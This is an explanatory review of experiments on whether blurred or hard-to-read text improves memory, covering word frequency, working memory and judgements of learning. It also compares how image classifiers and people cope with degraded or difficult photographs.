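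Hard-to-read material can also increase false memories. *Disfluent presentations lead to the creation of more false memories* used a task in which people study lists of related words and often falsely remember a related word that was never on the list. People who saw the lists in a harder-to-read form recalled and recognised the real words as well as the others did, but they falsely remembered more of the related words, an effect that counting only correct answers would have missed.

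### Strong and weak blur

The effect of blur on memory can depend heavily on the details of an experiment. Yue, Castel and Bjork tested it in five experiments with about 25 students each (*When disfluency is—and is not—a desirable difficulty*, 2012). In four of them, every student saw both clear and slightly blurred words, rated from 1 to 100 how confident they were of remembering each one, and then took a memory test.

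| Time per word | Test | Blurred words remembered | Clear words remembered | Rating, blurred | Rating, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | Recall | 25.3% | 29.1% | 48 | 59 |
| 2 seconds | Recall | 22.5% | 26.5% | 45 | 51 |
| 5 seconds | Recall | 29.4% | 31.7% | 44 | 48 |
| 2 seconds | Recognition | 77% | 80% | 55 | 64 |

Blur didn't help in any of these experiments. In the fifth, each student saw only clear words or only blurred ones, and the two groups did not differ in recall.

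In *Perceptual blurring and recognition memory*, Rosner, Davis and Milliken (2015) found instead that people recognised blurry words better than clear ones. The benefit persisted despite changes to list length, the task between study and test, and whether people were trying to learn the words. Unlike the benefit of masking, it also appeared when people saw only blurry or only clear words.

The memory benefit of blurring disappeared when the blur was weaker or when people rated their learning after each word. Yue and colleagues had used a fairly mild blur and asked for ratings, so either could explain why they found no benefit.

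Other researchers have since repeated the result with strong blur. In *The attentional boost effect and perceptual degradation* (2022), students read aloud common five-letter nouns, each shown for 0.7 seconds. They then did ten minutes of arithmetic and took a surprise recognition test. The memory score was the share of studied words that students recognised minus the share of new words they wrongly said they had seen. In the simplest of the four experiments, with 24 students, the score was 0.32 for blurry words and 0.22 for clear ones. In the other three, coloured dots appeared briefly with each word, and students also had to press a key when the dots were a target colour. Blurry words scored 0.06 or 0.07 higher than clear ones in these experiments.

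The students saw each old word at test in the same form as at study, with blurred words blurred again, so some of the advantage could come from the test conditions. These are unlikely to explain all of it, because Geller and colleagues tested everyone with clear print and still found that heavy blur improved memory for common words.

Text that is harder to read is not always remembered better. *Would disfluency by any other name still be disfluent?* (Geller, 2017), a dissertation with six experiments, found no benefit from blur but did find one from cursive handwriting, and easy-to-read cursive tended to help more than hard-to-read cursive. These results could fit together if a little difficulty has no effect on memory, more helps and too much harms it. Diemand-Yauman and colleagues had suggested something like this. But there is no common scale of severity for blur, handwriting and typefaces,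 so a researcher who finds no benefit can always say that the text was too easy or too hard to read, which makes the idea hard to refute.

### Exposure time and type of test

Yue and colleagues concluded that blur impairs memory only when people have little time, but their four experiments are about as consistent with a small, steady loss from mild blur at every exposure time. They based their conclusion on a significant loss at 2 seconds and no significant loss at 5 seconds. Those losses were 4.0 and 2.3 points, and the reported statistics imply a standard error of about 1.8 points for each, so the 1.7-point difference between them is well within chance. At half a second, when time should have mattered most, the loss was 3.8 points, about the same as at 2 seconds, and was only marginally significant.

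Half a second of exposure may be too long to produce the benefit that Nairne found. Yue and colleagues suggest that people who see a word for a tenth of a second have to reconstruct it, whereas people who see it for half a second can read it even if it is blurred. Yet longer exposure doesn't always remove a benefit. The strongly blurred words in the 2022 experiments were visible for 0.7 seconds, and Geller's dissertation found a benefit only when people had enough time to study each word. Chang and Brainerd (2022) report in *Association and dissociation between judgments of learning and memory* that cursive words had an advantage at 2 seconds but not at half a second. The best exposure time seems to depend on the kind of degradation.

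The type of test may matter too. Earlier studies by Nairne and Mulligan found that masking helps recognition more than recall. One proposed reason is that struggling to make out a word teaches readers more about its appearance, which helps recognition, but not about its meaning, which would help recall. Consistent with this, the clearest benefits of blur come from recognition tests. When words were shown for 2 seconds, Yue and colleagues found that blur significantly reduced recall but made no significant difference to recognition.

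That comparison is less informative than it looks, because recognition scores were also 3 points lower for blurred words, and the two experiments tested different students. On the logit scale, blur lowered recall and recognition by similar amounts, 0.22 and 0.18. The type of test doesn't explain the results of the original font studies either, since the alien experiment asked people to recall features and found a benefit.

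### Surprise tests

Geller's dissertation found a benefit of disfluency only when people did not expect a memory test. Geller and Peterson (2021) later reported that the effect of Sans Forgetica also depends on whether people expect a test. This may be because people who expect a test already study the clear words carefully, so the hard-to-read ones have no advantage. The 2022 experiments fit this pattern because their tests were a surprise.

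Some results don't fit the idea that expecting a test removes the benefit of degraded text. Rosner and colleagues found that blur helped whether or not people were trying to learn the words, and the people who studied the aliens benefited even though they knew they had to memorise them. Expecting a test may reduce the benefit without always removing it, or it may matter more for some kinds of degradation than for others.

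If the benefit depends on the test being a surprise, it would have little use in schools, where pupils usually know they will be tested. It could still matter for material that people read without studying, such as signs or advertisements.

### What people expect to remember

A judgement of learning is a learner's estimate of how likely they are to remember an item. Students use these estimates to decide what to study again and when to stop. In four experiments by Yue and colleagues, students saw both blurred and clear words and rated the blurred ones 4 to 10 points lower. In a fifth experiment, each student saw only one kind of word, and the ratings did not differ. People seem to lower their estimates for blurred words only when they have clearer words to compare them with.

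Those students were partly right, since they did remember slightly fewer of the blurred words. Text size gives a better test of whether people misjudge their memory. In 2008, Rhodes and Castel showed people words in 18-point and 48-point type. People expected to remember more of the large words but recalled about the same number of each, and they made the same mistake even after a warning.

Chang and Brainerd combined the later studies, with 93 experiments on judgements of learning and 103 on memory. Larger type raised the judgements by 0.38 standard deviations and memory by 0.05, which would be half a point on a test with a standard deviation of 10 points. The effect on memory is too small to matter to a student, but its 95 percent confidence interval, 0.02 to 0.08, excludes zero. The usual statement that text size changes confidence but not memory is therefore slightly wrong. The mismatch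 was clearest in comparisons of very small type (17 points or less) with medium type, where the larger words raised judgements by 0.39 and memory by almost nothing.

People might expect to remember large words better because they are easier to read, or because they believe that large words are important or memorable. Chang and Brainerd's analysis favours the second explanation. Type larger than about 160 points is harder to read than medium type, so the first explanation predicts lower ratings for it, but people rated very large words about 0.65 standard deviations higher than medium ones. When experimenters told people that larger words were harder to read or to remember, the effect of size on judgements fell to 0.02, although this estimate comes from only six results.

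People remembered words in very large type better than words in medium type, by 0.22 standard deviations. This gives some support to the idea that difficulty helps memory, but very small type, which is also harder to read than medium type, brought no such benefit on average.

Asking for judgements may affect these results. In the studies that did not ask for them, people remembered words in smaller type slightly better, by 0.09 standard deviations. This estimate is based on 16 results and is only modestly significant (p = 0.034), but it is consistent with Rosner and colleagues' finding that rating each word removed the benefit of blur. Stopping to rate each word may lead people to think harder about the easy ones or distract them from the difficult ones. Either way, experiments that measure confidence and memory together may understate how much degraded text can help memory.

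## Does the effect of degradation on memory depend on how hard the material is?

Blur and awkward typefaces improve memory in some experiments and not in others, possibly because the benefit depends on how hard the material already is. A little visual difficulty might strengthen memory only when the reader has effort to spare, and a reader already struggling with the material may have none. Testing this requires an experiment that varies both degradation and difficulty. The largest is the word-frequency experiment by Geller and colleagues, which was designed to compare three accounts of this memory benefit, known as the disfluency effect.

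### Three accounts of the disfluency effect

Diemand-Yauman and colleagues relied on the metacognitive account, in which text that feels difficult makes readers think harder, but only after they have recognised the word. If the feeling of difficulty produces the benefit, the kind of degradation should matter little, and mild blur should also help as long as the reader notices it.

In the compensatory account, which Neil Mulligan proposed in 1996, the benefit arises during word recognition. When the letters are unclear, readers rely more on their knowledge of words and meanings to identify the word, and this extra processing strengthens the memory. Blur too weak to require this help should bring no benefit. *Experiment 3*, an online notebook with an earlier analysis of the word-frequency data, explains that rare words should benefit because they need the most help from the reader's knowledge.

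Ptok and colleagues developed the stage-specific account in experiments on conflicting information. People saw a word such as "chair" together with a distractor that either fitted its meaning ("inanimate") or contradicted it ("alive"). Contradictory distractors slowed people down but improved their later memory for the words. Distractors that conflicted only with the required response, such as "left" or "right", also slowed them down but did not improve memory. Pupil measurements indicated extra effort in both cases, so effort alone could not explain the better memory. On this account, effort improves memory only when it goes into processing meaning, and it draws on a limited supply of attention. Blur therefore adds little for rare words, which already attract attention, and more for common words, which skilled readers process almost automatically.

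To tell the accounts apart, Geller and colleagues fitted an ex-Gaussian curve to the whole distribution of reaction times. This curve combines a bell curve with a long tail of slow responses. Its parameter μ is the centre of the bell, and τ is the length of the tail. A delay on every trial raises μ, and extra thinking on only some trials raises τ. Other researchers dispute the convention of linking μ to early processing and τ to late processing.

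| Account | Strong blur changes | Memory after mild blur | Rare words after strong blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive | τ | Better than clear | No specific prediction |
| Compensatory | μ | Same as clear | Better than clear |
| Stage-specific | μ and τ | Same as clear | Little or no benefit |

### Strong blur in lexical decision

Two experiments, each with 216 students, combined lexical decision with a surprise recognition test. Both used only common words, so they can test the accounts but not the effect of difficulty. Strong blur raised μ by 107 milliseconds in one experiment and 118 in the other, and made the tail of the response-time distribution about 50 percent longer in both. Mild blur raised μ by only 16 and 10 milliseconds and left the tail unchanged.

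Strong blur improved recognition by 0.13 and 0.10 on the sensitivity scale, and mild blur made no clear difference. In the second experiment every test word appeared in clear print, so the benefit did not come from seeing the same blurred image twice.

The shift of the whole distribution is evidence against a purely metacognitive account. The lack of a benefit from mild blur is weaker evidence against it, because readers may not notice a delay of 10 to 16 milliseconds.

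### Common and rare words

In the word-frequency experiment, the 432 people picking out animals saw 45 animal names and 90 other words, half of them common and half rare. The words appeared in clear print, mild blur or strong blur, with each word shown in every condition across participants. The surprise test mixed the 90 non-animal words with 90 new ones, and the analysis left out the animal names.

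Strong blur widened the response-time gap between rare and common words at every speed, and most among the slowest responses. The table gives this gap in milliseconds. The 10 percent column shows it at the point where readers had given their fastest tenth of responses, and the 90 percent column at the point where the slowest tenth began.

| | 10% | 30% | Median | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
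| Clear | 12 | 17 | 19 | 19 | 25 |
| Mild blur | 10 | 12 | 12 | 14 | 18 |
| Strong blur | 31 | 42 | 49 | 67 | 98 |

The over-additive pattern holds on the usual alternative scales. In *Experiment 3*, mean times for common and rare words were 705 and 723 milliseconds in clear print, and 961 and 1,016 under strong blur. Rarity therefore slowed readers by 2.6 percent in clear print and 5.7 percent under strong blur. Its effect is also larger under strong blur when the means are converted to speeds. Some other rescaling of the times could still remove the interaction in principle, because rare words took longer in both clear and blurred print, and blur slowed reading of both common and rare words.

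In the ex-Gaussian model, this interaction appears in the tail. Strong blur lengthened the tail about 15 percent more for rare words than for common ones, while the interaction on μ was about 6 milliseconds and could be zero. Geller and colleagues interpret the longer tail as a sign of extra late processing. However, in the diffusion model a lower drift rate also lengthens the slow tail, so equal losses of drift rate on rare and common words could produce a similar pattern. Geller and colleagues fitted the diffusion model only to the lexical decision experiments.

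Accuracy is not a useful test of the interaction because readers were right on about 98 percent of all trials, leaving few errors to compare. The estimated interaction was −0.01 logits, with a plausible range from −0.47 to 0.44, so strong blur could have raised the odds of an error 1.6 times as much for one kind of word as for the other. Readers could also be right without making out a blurred word, because none of the analysed words named an animal and "not an animal" was always the correct answer.

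### Blur helped memory for common words only

Strong blur improved recognition by 0.076 on average, compared with clear print and mild blur taken together. The improvement was 0.086 larger for common words than for rare ones. Combining these figures with the estimates for mild blur gives the change from clear print for each kind of word.

| | Mild blur | Strong blur |
|---|---|---|
| Common words | +0.04 | +0.14 |
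| Rare words | −0.06 | 0.00 |

Each of these four figures has a standard error of about 0.03, if we treat the model's estimates as independent. Strong blur therefore clearly helped memory for common words, but its benefit for rare words was close to zero. Geller and colleagues also report that mild blur helped common words, but the evidence for this is weak. The interaction for mild blur reflects a small loss on rare words at least as much as a gain on common ones.

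Even the clear benefit is small. On an unbiased test with equal numbers of old and new words, a gain of 0.14 would raise a score of 69 percent to about 72 percent. Geller and colleagues say that many of their memory effects fall wholly or partly within a range that statisticians conventionally treat as negligible.

The result contradicts the compensatory prediction that rare words should benefit from blur, and it fits the stage-specific account. That account offers two possible reasons for the missing benefit. If rare words already have the reader's full attention, blur adds nothing and memory should stay the same. If blur and rarity together exhaust the reader, memory could fall below its level for clear print. The estimate of 0.00 is more consistent with the first explanation but does not rule out some exhaustion.

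A simpler explanation is that strong blur may have left some rare words unread, since readers could decide a word was not an animal without identifying it. Poor memory for the unread words could then have cancelled out a real benefit for the words they did read. Asking people to read each word aloud would test this.

### Does the memory interaction depend on the scale?

People remembered rare words better than common ones overall, and in clear print the advantage was about 0.36 on the sensitivity scale. Degradation might therefore have shown no benefit for rare words because scores were compressed near the top of the scale.

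The check by Garcia-Marques and colleagues compares the interaction with the smaller of the two main effects. If we set common words in clear print to zero, the other cells are 0.36 for rare words in clear print, 0.14 for common words under strong blur and 0.36 for rare words under strong blur. The sums are about 0.14 for blur, 0.59 for rarity and 0.13 for the interaction, so the interaction is almost exactly at the limit set by the blur effect. This is one of the borderline cases Wagenmakers and colleagues described, in which the conclusion depends on whether one effect is truly zero.

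If strong blur improves memory for rare words at all, some monotonic scale would make that benefit equal to the benefit for common words. But the scale would have to compress high scores strongly. If the true benefit for rare words is 0.06, near the upper end of what the data allow, that gain would have to count for as much as a gain of 0.14 does for common words, whose starting scores are only 0.36 lower. The sensitivity scale already stretches high scores, so a compression this strong is unlikely unless people were close to perfect on rare words.

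Another problem is deciding which words count as hard, since rare words are slow to read but easy to recognise later. Blur improved memory for common words but not for rare ones, shrinking the advantage of rare words from 0.36 to 0.23. If we count a benefit as a negative cost, this interaction is over-additive when "hard" means hard to read, but under-additive when it means hard to recognise on the memory test. Degradation can therefore help memory for easy items and do nothing for hard ones, but only if difficulty refers to processing at study.

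### Is extra attention the reason?

If rare words gain nothing from blur because they already attract attention, then anything else that attracts attention should also make blur redundant. *The attentional boost effect and perceptual degradation* tested this with target detection. People remember a word or picture better if it appears at the same time as a signal they must respond to, and researchers attribute this boost to a brief rise in attention. Mulligan and colleagues had found a boost for common words but not for rare ones, which suggested that rarity and target detection draw on the same attention. Prull later found an equal boost for both kinds of word.

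In this study, the signal was a pair of dots in a target colour, shown with a clear or blurred word. All the words were common. If blur and targets raise attention in the same way, targets should boost memory less for blurred words. The table shows this boost on the sensitivity scale, calculated from the average rates of "old" responses.

| Share of trials with a target | Students | Boost, clear words | Boost, blurred words |
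|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 20% | 36 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 24 | 0.13 | 0.25 |

The boost was never smaller for blurred words. It was larger in the experiment with targets on half of the trials, although that interaction only just reached significance (p = 0.05). The groups were small, and the researchers calculated that they could reliably detect only fairly large effects, so they may have missed some overlap between blur and target detection.

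This doesn't fit well with the idea that blur is redundant wherever attention is already high. The researchers suggest that blur and targets might still use one pool of attention, if the pool is large enough for both or if they draw on it at different moments. Either could be true, but a theory that allows both explanations is hard to test because it fits the results whether or not the effects of blur and targets overlap.

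Geller's earlier experiments with cursive handwriting bear on the capacity limit. In pooled data from three experiments, students remembered words in easy-to-read cursive better than printed words by 0.47 standard deviations, and words in hard-to-read cursive better by 0.28. The compensatory account predicts the opposite order, because readers should rely more on their knowledge when the handwriting is worse. The experiments suggest that too much degradation reduces the benefit, but they don't test whether harder material also does, because all of the words were common.

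### Texts with many connected ideas

Word frequency is a narrow measure of difficulty. Researchers who study learning from texts often measure difficulty by element interactivity, the number of pieces of information a learner has to hold in mind together to understand the material. Learning vocabulary has low element interactivity because each word can be learned separately, while learning how an engine works has high element interactivity.

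*Challenging the notion of a general disfluency effect* (2026) tested whether hard-to-read material helps only when element interactivity is low. In the first experiment, 76 students read a text about communities of species, which the researchers made harder to read by repeatedly printing and scanning it. They kept the content the same but wrote it in either short main clauses with about 1.5 elements each or long sentences with subordinate clauses and about 3.7 elements each. In the second experiment, 74 students studied a diagram of linked genetics concepts, with the information in either a few boxes or many.

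In both experiments, the hard-to-read version improved recall when element interactivity was low and made no significant difference when it was high, although the researchers had predicted that it would do harm there. Pooled over the two experiments, the interaction between legibility and element interactivity was 0.61 standard deviations for recall (p = 0.02) and 0.38 for applying the material to new problems (p = 0.045).

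This is the same pattern as with common and rare words, but the evidence is weaker. The experiment's four groups had about 19 students each, a sample size chosen to detect a large effect. The improvements in recall on the easy material were barely significant (p = 0.043 and 0.045). Students also didn't rate the more spread-out diagram as more complex, so it may have been harder to navigate without containing harder ideas.

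Students set their own pace and spent longer on the hard-to-read versions. Extra time alone can't easily explain the pattern, since the researchers found no sign that the increase depended on element interactivity. But the extra time matters to anyone who wants to use the method. After the researchers accounted for it, the hard-to-read text no longer improved recall, and the hard-to-read diagram produced less learning for the time spent.

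### Working-memory capacity

The same text can be easy for one learner and hard for another, so a capacity limit should also produce differences between people. Lehmann, Goussios and Seufert (2015), in *Working memory capacity and disfluency effect*, gave students a two-page text about time zones in either black Arial or grey Haettenschweiler, a typeface also used in the classroom study. They had measured each student's working memory, the ability to hold and update information over a few seconds, with a task in which people remember numbers in a grid and add or subtract one as arrows appear. They tested 65 students and analysed the 47 with a medium level of prior knowledge.

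The two groups had nearly the same average scores on the recall test, 60 percent with Arial and 62 percent with the hard-to-read Haettenschweiler. With Haettenschweiler, though, recall was about 11 percentage points higher for each additional standard deviation of working memory, while with Arial working memory made no difference. According to the regression, a student one standard deviation above the mean in working memory would score about 14 points higher with Haettenschweiler than with Arial, and a student one standard deviation below the mean would score about 9 points lower.

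A reversal like this would be valuable evidence, because no monotonic change of scale can remove it. Lehmann and colleagues found a similar interaction on a comprehension test, but none on problems that required applying the material, for which they had expected working memory to matter most. Their comprehension slope for the hard-to-read text also looks like a copying error. It is reported as 10.66, the same as the recall slope, but their other comprehension results imply 8.72.

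The interaction between typeface and working memory has not replicated. An online replication with 96 participants found no effect of typeface, working memory or their combination on any of the three tests. *A Multiverse Lack of Replication for Working Memory Capacity* then repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 220 people, more than four times the original sample. The researchers registered their plan in advance and analysed the data under many combinations of reasonable choices, including a different measure of working memory, and found no effect under any combination.

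## Do image classifiers lose more on hard images, and do people?

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of categories. The evidence suggests that classifiers lose more percentage points of accuracy on hard photographs than on easy ones, at least when the degradation is mild. Most of this evidence is indirect, and there is even less about people. Researchers have compared classifiers with people on blurred and noisy photographs since 2017, and others have worked out which photographs are hard, but very few have combined the two.

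### The first comparisons

Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, asked 15 online workers to sort ImageNet photographs of dogs into ten breeds. The researchers chose similar-looking breeds to make the task difficult, and degraded each photograph with either blur or random noise at five strengths. Three networks already trained to classify ImageNet did the same task after some extra training on the ten breeds.

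In Dodge and Karam's study, people averaged 93 percent accuracy on clean photographs, and the networks did about as well. People did much better than the networks on degraded photographs, even when the networks had further training on the same kind of degradation. Blur lowered people's accuracy faster than noise did, while noise lowered the networks' accuracy more.

The design probably exaggerated the gap. Dodge and Karam showed the most degraded version of each photograph first, and moved to a milder version only after a wrong answer. A correct answer counted for all the milder versions too. By the mildest of the five versions, someone who guessed at random each time would be marked correct on 41 percent of the photographs (1 − 0.9⁵), while a network that named the same breed every time would be marked correct on only 10 percent. The networks took the test in the same way, but those without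 extra training on degraded images assigned most of the heavily degraded photographs to one or two breeds, so repeated attempts helped them less.

Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, used 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, and tested people in a laboratory. Each photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern that interrupted further processing, to bring people closer to the networks' single pass over an image. Five people took part in the noise experiment. The table shows accuracy without noise and with a small amount of it.

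| | No noise | Light noise | Drop in points | Drop in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% | 5.4 | 0.31 |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% | 45.9 | 2.43 |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% | 47.7 | 2.16 |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% | 50.7 | 2.28 |

VGG-16 was more accurate than people without noise and much less accurate with it. Because the order reversed, noise hurt VGG-16 more than it hurt people under any monotonic change of the accuracy scale. But this result compares VGG-16 with people on the same photographs, so it cannot show whether either lost more accuracy on the hard ones.

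Noise also biased the networks' answers. At a higher noise level, AlexNet answered "bottle" for 92 percent of the photographs and GoogLeNet for 86 percent, while people still spread their answers across the categories. A network that labels every photograph "bottle" classifies all the bottles correctly, so bottles would look like the most robust category. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) reports this effect in another network, which kept strikingly high accuracy on one category under noise while assigning many other images to it. Comparisons between easy and hard categories therefore need to account for the answers a network tends to give when the image provides little information.

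*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) extended the comparison to twelve distortions and newer networks, with 82,880 human trials. People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People did better on every other distortion, by small margins for low contrast and larger ones for noise, blur and rotation.

### Why training on one distortion did not carry over

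In their 2018 study, Geirhos and colleagues trained networks from scratch on degraded photographs, using a separate network for each distortion. Each network beat people on the distortion it was trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns some pixels black or white, performed close to chance on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount. The reverse was also true, although the two kinds of noise look similar to people.

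Training on many distortions didn't solve the problem. Two further networks trained on eight distortions each and did well on all of them, but they scored 11 to 14 percent on the one kind of noise missing from their training. Guessing would give about 6 percent, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70 percent.

One likely reason is that the network learns the statistics of a particular distortion instead of a general way to separate an object from whatever covers it. For example, ignoring extreme pixels would help with salt-and-pepper noise but do little against uniform noise, which may produce no extreme pixels. Geirhos and colleagues (2017) suggest that networks might treat noise as part of an object's texture, whereas people perceive it as a layer in front of the object. Neither study tested these explanations, and the 2018 study leaves open whether the cause is the networks'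 design, training data or training method.

Later evidence supports the idea that networks are sensitive to differences that hardly matter to people. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, found that four kinds of noise lowered people's accuracy in nearly the same way. Networks did better under heavy noise when it was uniform than when it followed a bell curve.

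### How the gap has narrowed

Many newer classifiers train on hundreds of millions of web images, some of them blurred, noisy or badly compressed. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *LAION-C* that a good score on blurred or noisy images may only show that a model has trained on similar ones. They designed six artificial distortions that rarely occur online, such as rebuilding a photograph from tiny unrelated pictures or covering it with stickers. They then tested 58 models and 19 people.

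The best model clearly beat the best person on three of the distortions and performed similarly on the other three, although people beat every model on the strongest version of one. This is a large change from 2018. However, the comparison uses the best of 58 models and the best of 19 people in each condition, which gives the models more chances of a top score.

Shen and colleagues reached a less favourable result for networks, using 14 common corruptions and 7,718 online participants. They measured severity by how much visual information a corruption removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). No network matched people's average accuracy over the whole range, and the gap was largest for blur. With Gaussian noise, the three best networks overtook people only at severities above 0.85.

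They summarised each comparison as the share of the human accuracy curve that a network reaches:

1 − (area by which the human curve lies above the network's) / (area under the human curve).

A standard ResNet-50 scored 0.64 for one kind of blur and 0.83 after further training on corrupted images. Shen and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, since Shen and colleagues asked whether any single network matches people at every severity, while Li and colleagues picked the best model separately for each condition.

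People and networks also fail on different photographs. Researchers measure this with error consistency, which is 0 if two observers share no more errors than their accuracies would predict and 1 if they fail on exactly the same images. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) describes a test of 52 networks in which even the best was only about half as consistent with people as people were with each other.

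For accurate networks, part of that gap follows from how error consistency is calculated. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that a model's error consistency with people must approach zero as its accuracy approaches 100 percent. Suppose a person gets 75 percent of photographs right and a network gets 95 percent. They would agree on 72.5 percent by chance. Even if the network fails only on photographs that the person also gets wrong, they agree on 80 percent, and error consistency is (0.80 − 0.725)/(1 − 0.725) = 0.27. Two people who each score 75 percent could reach 1. A low value for an accurate network is therefore weak evidence that the photographs hard for it differ from those hard for people.

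People may still have an advantage under some extreme degradation. In *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), people compared pairs of faces, one of them at low resolution. When that face had only 5 pixels between the eyes, people were right about 35 percent of the time and the face recognition system ArcFace 27 percent, both below chance. An algorithm had selected the pairs for their difficulty, which helps to explain the low accuracy. This selection may also have put ArcFace at a disadvantage, if ArcFace makes mistakes similar to that algorithm's.

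### How long people need to see a photograph

To find out whether degradation lowers accuracy more on hard photographs, researchers need a measure of difficulty that does not come from the classifier under test. Mayo and colleagues developed one such measure, minimum viewing time. They took 2,500 photographs from ImageNet and 2,500 from ObjectNet, a set of household objects that paid online workers photographed at home. Online viewers saw each photograph for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds, then saw a mask and chose one of 50 names. Seven people saw each photograph at each of six durations, which gave 200,382 usable judgements.

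ImageNet and ObjectNet contained almost no hard photographs, and slightly under 90 percent of performance on these tests came from photographs that are easy for people. The two sets had almost the same mix of difficulty, although ObjectNet's creators designed it to remove biases that make tests too easy for classifiers. People given ten seconds in a laboratory named nearly every photograph, including the hardest, but most classifiers were much less accurate on the hard ones.

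Showing a photograph for less time makes it harder to perceive without changing the correct answer, so it is a form of degradation. Mayo and colleagues found that shorter flashes lowered people's accuracy most on the hard photographs. But they had also used viewing time to define which photographs were hard, so this is not clear evidence that degradation and difficulty interact. A photograph with a minimum viewing time of 250 milliseconds is, by definition, one that most people miss at 150. A fair test would use one group of viewers to sort the photographs by difficulty and another to measure the effect of degradation.

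Hard photographs also tended to have unusual lighting or partly hidden objects, and some were blurry. Some of their difficulty may therefore come from degradation present before experimenters added more.

Mayo and colleagues then looked at families of classifiers, each consisting of one type of network in several sizes. In most families, larger networks had a smaller gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet accuracy on easy photographs but not on hard ones. CLIP, a family of models that learned from images paired with text, was the main exception and came closest to people, who showed no gap.

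The choice of scale could explain some of this. In an invented example, ObjectNet is one logit harder than ImageNet, hard photographs are two logits harder than easy ones, and a larger network gains 1.5 logits on every image.

| | Gap on easy photographs | Gap on hard photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Small network | 88.1 − 73.1 = 15.0 points | 50.0 − 26.9 = 23.1 points |
| Large network | 97.1 − 92.4 = 4.7 points | 81.8 − 62.2 = 19.5 points |

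The larger network improved equally in logits on all photographs, yet the gap shrank by 10 points on the easy ones and by less than 4 on the hard ones. Real families may differ from this example, but showing that they improve less on hard photographs would require an analysis in logits.

### Hard images are easier to attack

Adversarial attacks offer indirect evidence about hard images and degradation. An attacker changes the pixels slightly, in whatever way is most likely to fool the network, and people often can't see the difference. The 2022 study *Image recognition time for humans predicts adversarial vulnerability for models* measured accuracy under increasingly strong attacks and found that networks resisted them better on photographs that people recognise quickly. Defences against attacks also helped more on these photographs.

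The study's measure, the area under the curve of accuracy against attack strength, depends on both clean accuracy and how fast accuracy falls. A group of photographs with higher clean accuracy therefore has a larger area even if it loses accuracy at the same rate. Mayo and colleagues avoided part of this problem by measuring the smallest change needed to make the network misclassify photographs it had originally classified correctly. Photographs with longer viewing times needed smaller changes.

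This suggests that hard photographs lie closer to the point where the network would switch to another answer. If so, the same amount of blur should change more answers on hard photographs, even if it moves every photograph equally far towards that point. The effect would be over-additive in percentage points but additive in the unobserved distance to that point. But an adversarial attack uses the change that does the most damage, whereas noise and blur change the image without regard to the network, so the network could keep its answer under heavy noise even on a photograph that is easy to attack.

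### Difficulty measured from the networks

Other researchers measure an image's difficulty by how well networks classify it. In *Trivial or Impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) tested 11 very different models on the ImageNet test photographs. They called 46.0 percent of the photographs "trivial", because at least 10 of the models got them right, and 11.5 percent "impossible", because at least 10 got them wrong. The remaining 42.5 percent accounted for most of the differences between models.

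This is far from what independent errors would produce. In a related test, 13 variants of one network averaged 69 percent accuracy, and all 13 were right on 48 percent of the photographs. If all photographs were equally hard and the variants made errors independently, all 13 would be right on less than 1 percent of them (0.69¹³).

This split is a poor way to choose hard items for a study of degradation because accuracy on impossible photographs has almost no room to fall, which is the circular problem described earlier. The middle group is also difficult to use. When Meding and colleagues kept only those photographs, agreement between many pairs of models fell almost to zero, so a photograph that is hard for one model may be easy for another.

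Networks and people agree to some extent about which images are difficult. Meding and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs, one trivial and one impossible, and people picked the one that is easier for networks 81 percent of the time. That test used only the extremes of difficulty, whereas *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) used a full range of images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and a network that can spend more or less time on each one. Disagreement among people about an image predicted how long people took to classify it fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.57), but predicted how long the network took poorly (0.16).

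In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) measure how much processing an image needs inside a network. A network transforms an image in a series of layers. At each layer, they find the 30 training images whose internal representations are most similar and take the most common category among them as that layer's prediction. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which this prediction and all later ones match the network's final answer. A shallow prediction depth means the network in effect reached its answer early.

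Networks also learned images with shallow prediction depths earlier in training, classified them more accurately and gave more consistent answers to them when retrained on different data. An attacker had to change these images more to alter the answer. Mayo and colleagues found that photographs people needed to view for longer to recognize tended to have greater prediction depths.

Measures of how hard a photograph is for a network are only moderately linked to human viewing time. Mayo and colleagues used three such measures, namely prediction depth, how early a network learned each photograph, and how easily an attack fooled the network, to sort photographs into short, medium and long viewing times. They sorted 47.7 percent correctly. The paper's introduction describes this as accounting for about half of the variance in difficulty, but the result is much weaker than that, since random guessing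 would get a third right.

Prediction depth is useful for studying degradation because it does not depend on whether the network's answer was correct, so a group of photographs with deep predictions does not automatically start at zero accuracy. A researcher could measure depth on clean images with one network and then test how blur affects another.

### How blur changes the difficulty of images

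Sharma, Pahari and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models See Corruption as We See?*, came closest to studying difficulty and degradation together. They used item response theory, the family of models that includes the Rasch model, with networks in place of students and images in place of exam questions. In the standard four-parameter form, a network with ability θ classifies an image correctly with probability

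p = g + (λ − g)/(1 + exp(−γ(θ − β))).

Here β is the image's difficulty, g is the guessing floor, and γ, the discriminability, is how sharply the image separates strong networks from weak ones. The feasibility λ, which the simpler versions described earlier lack, is the highest accuracy that even an extremely able network could reach. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale. *On Evaluation of Vision Datasets and Models using Human Competency Frameworks* (2024) explains that when the two are equal, a network has a 50 percent chance of classifying the image correctly, if we ignore guessing and the ceiling.

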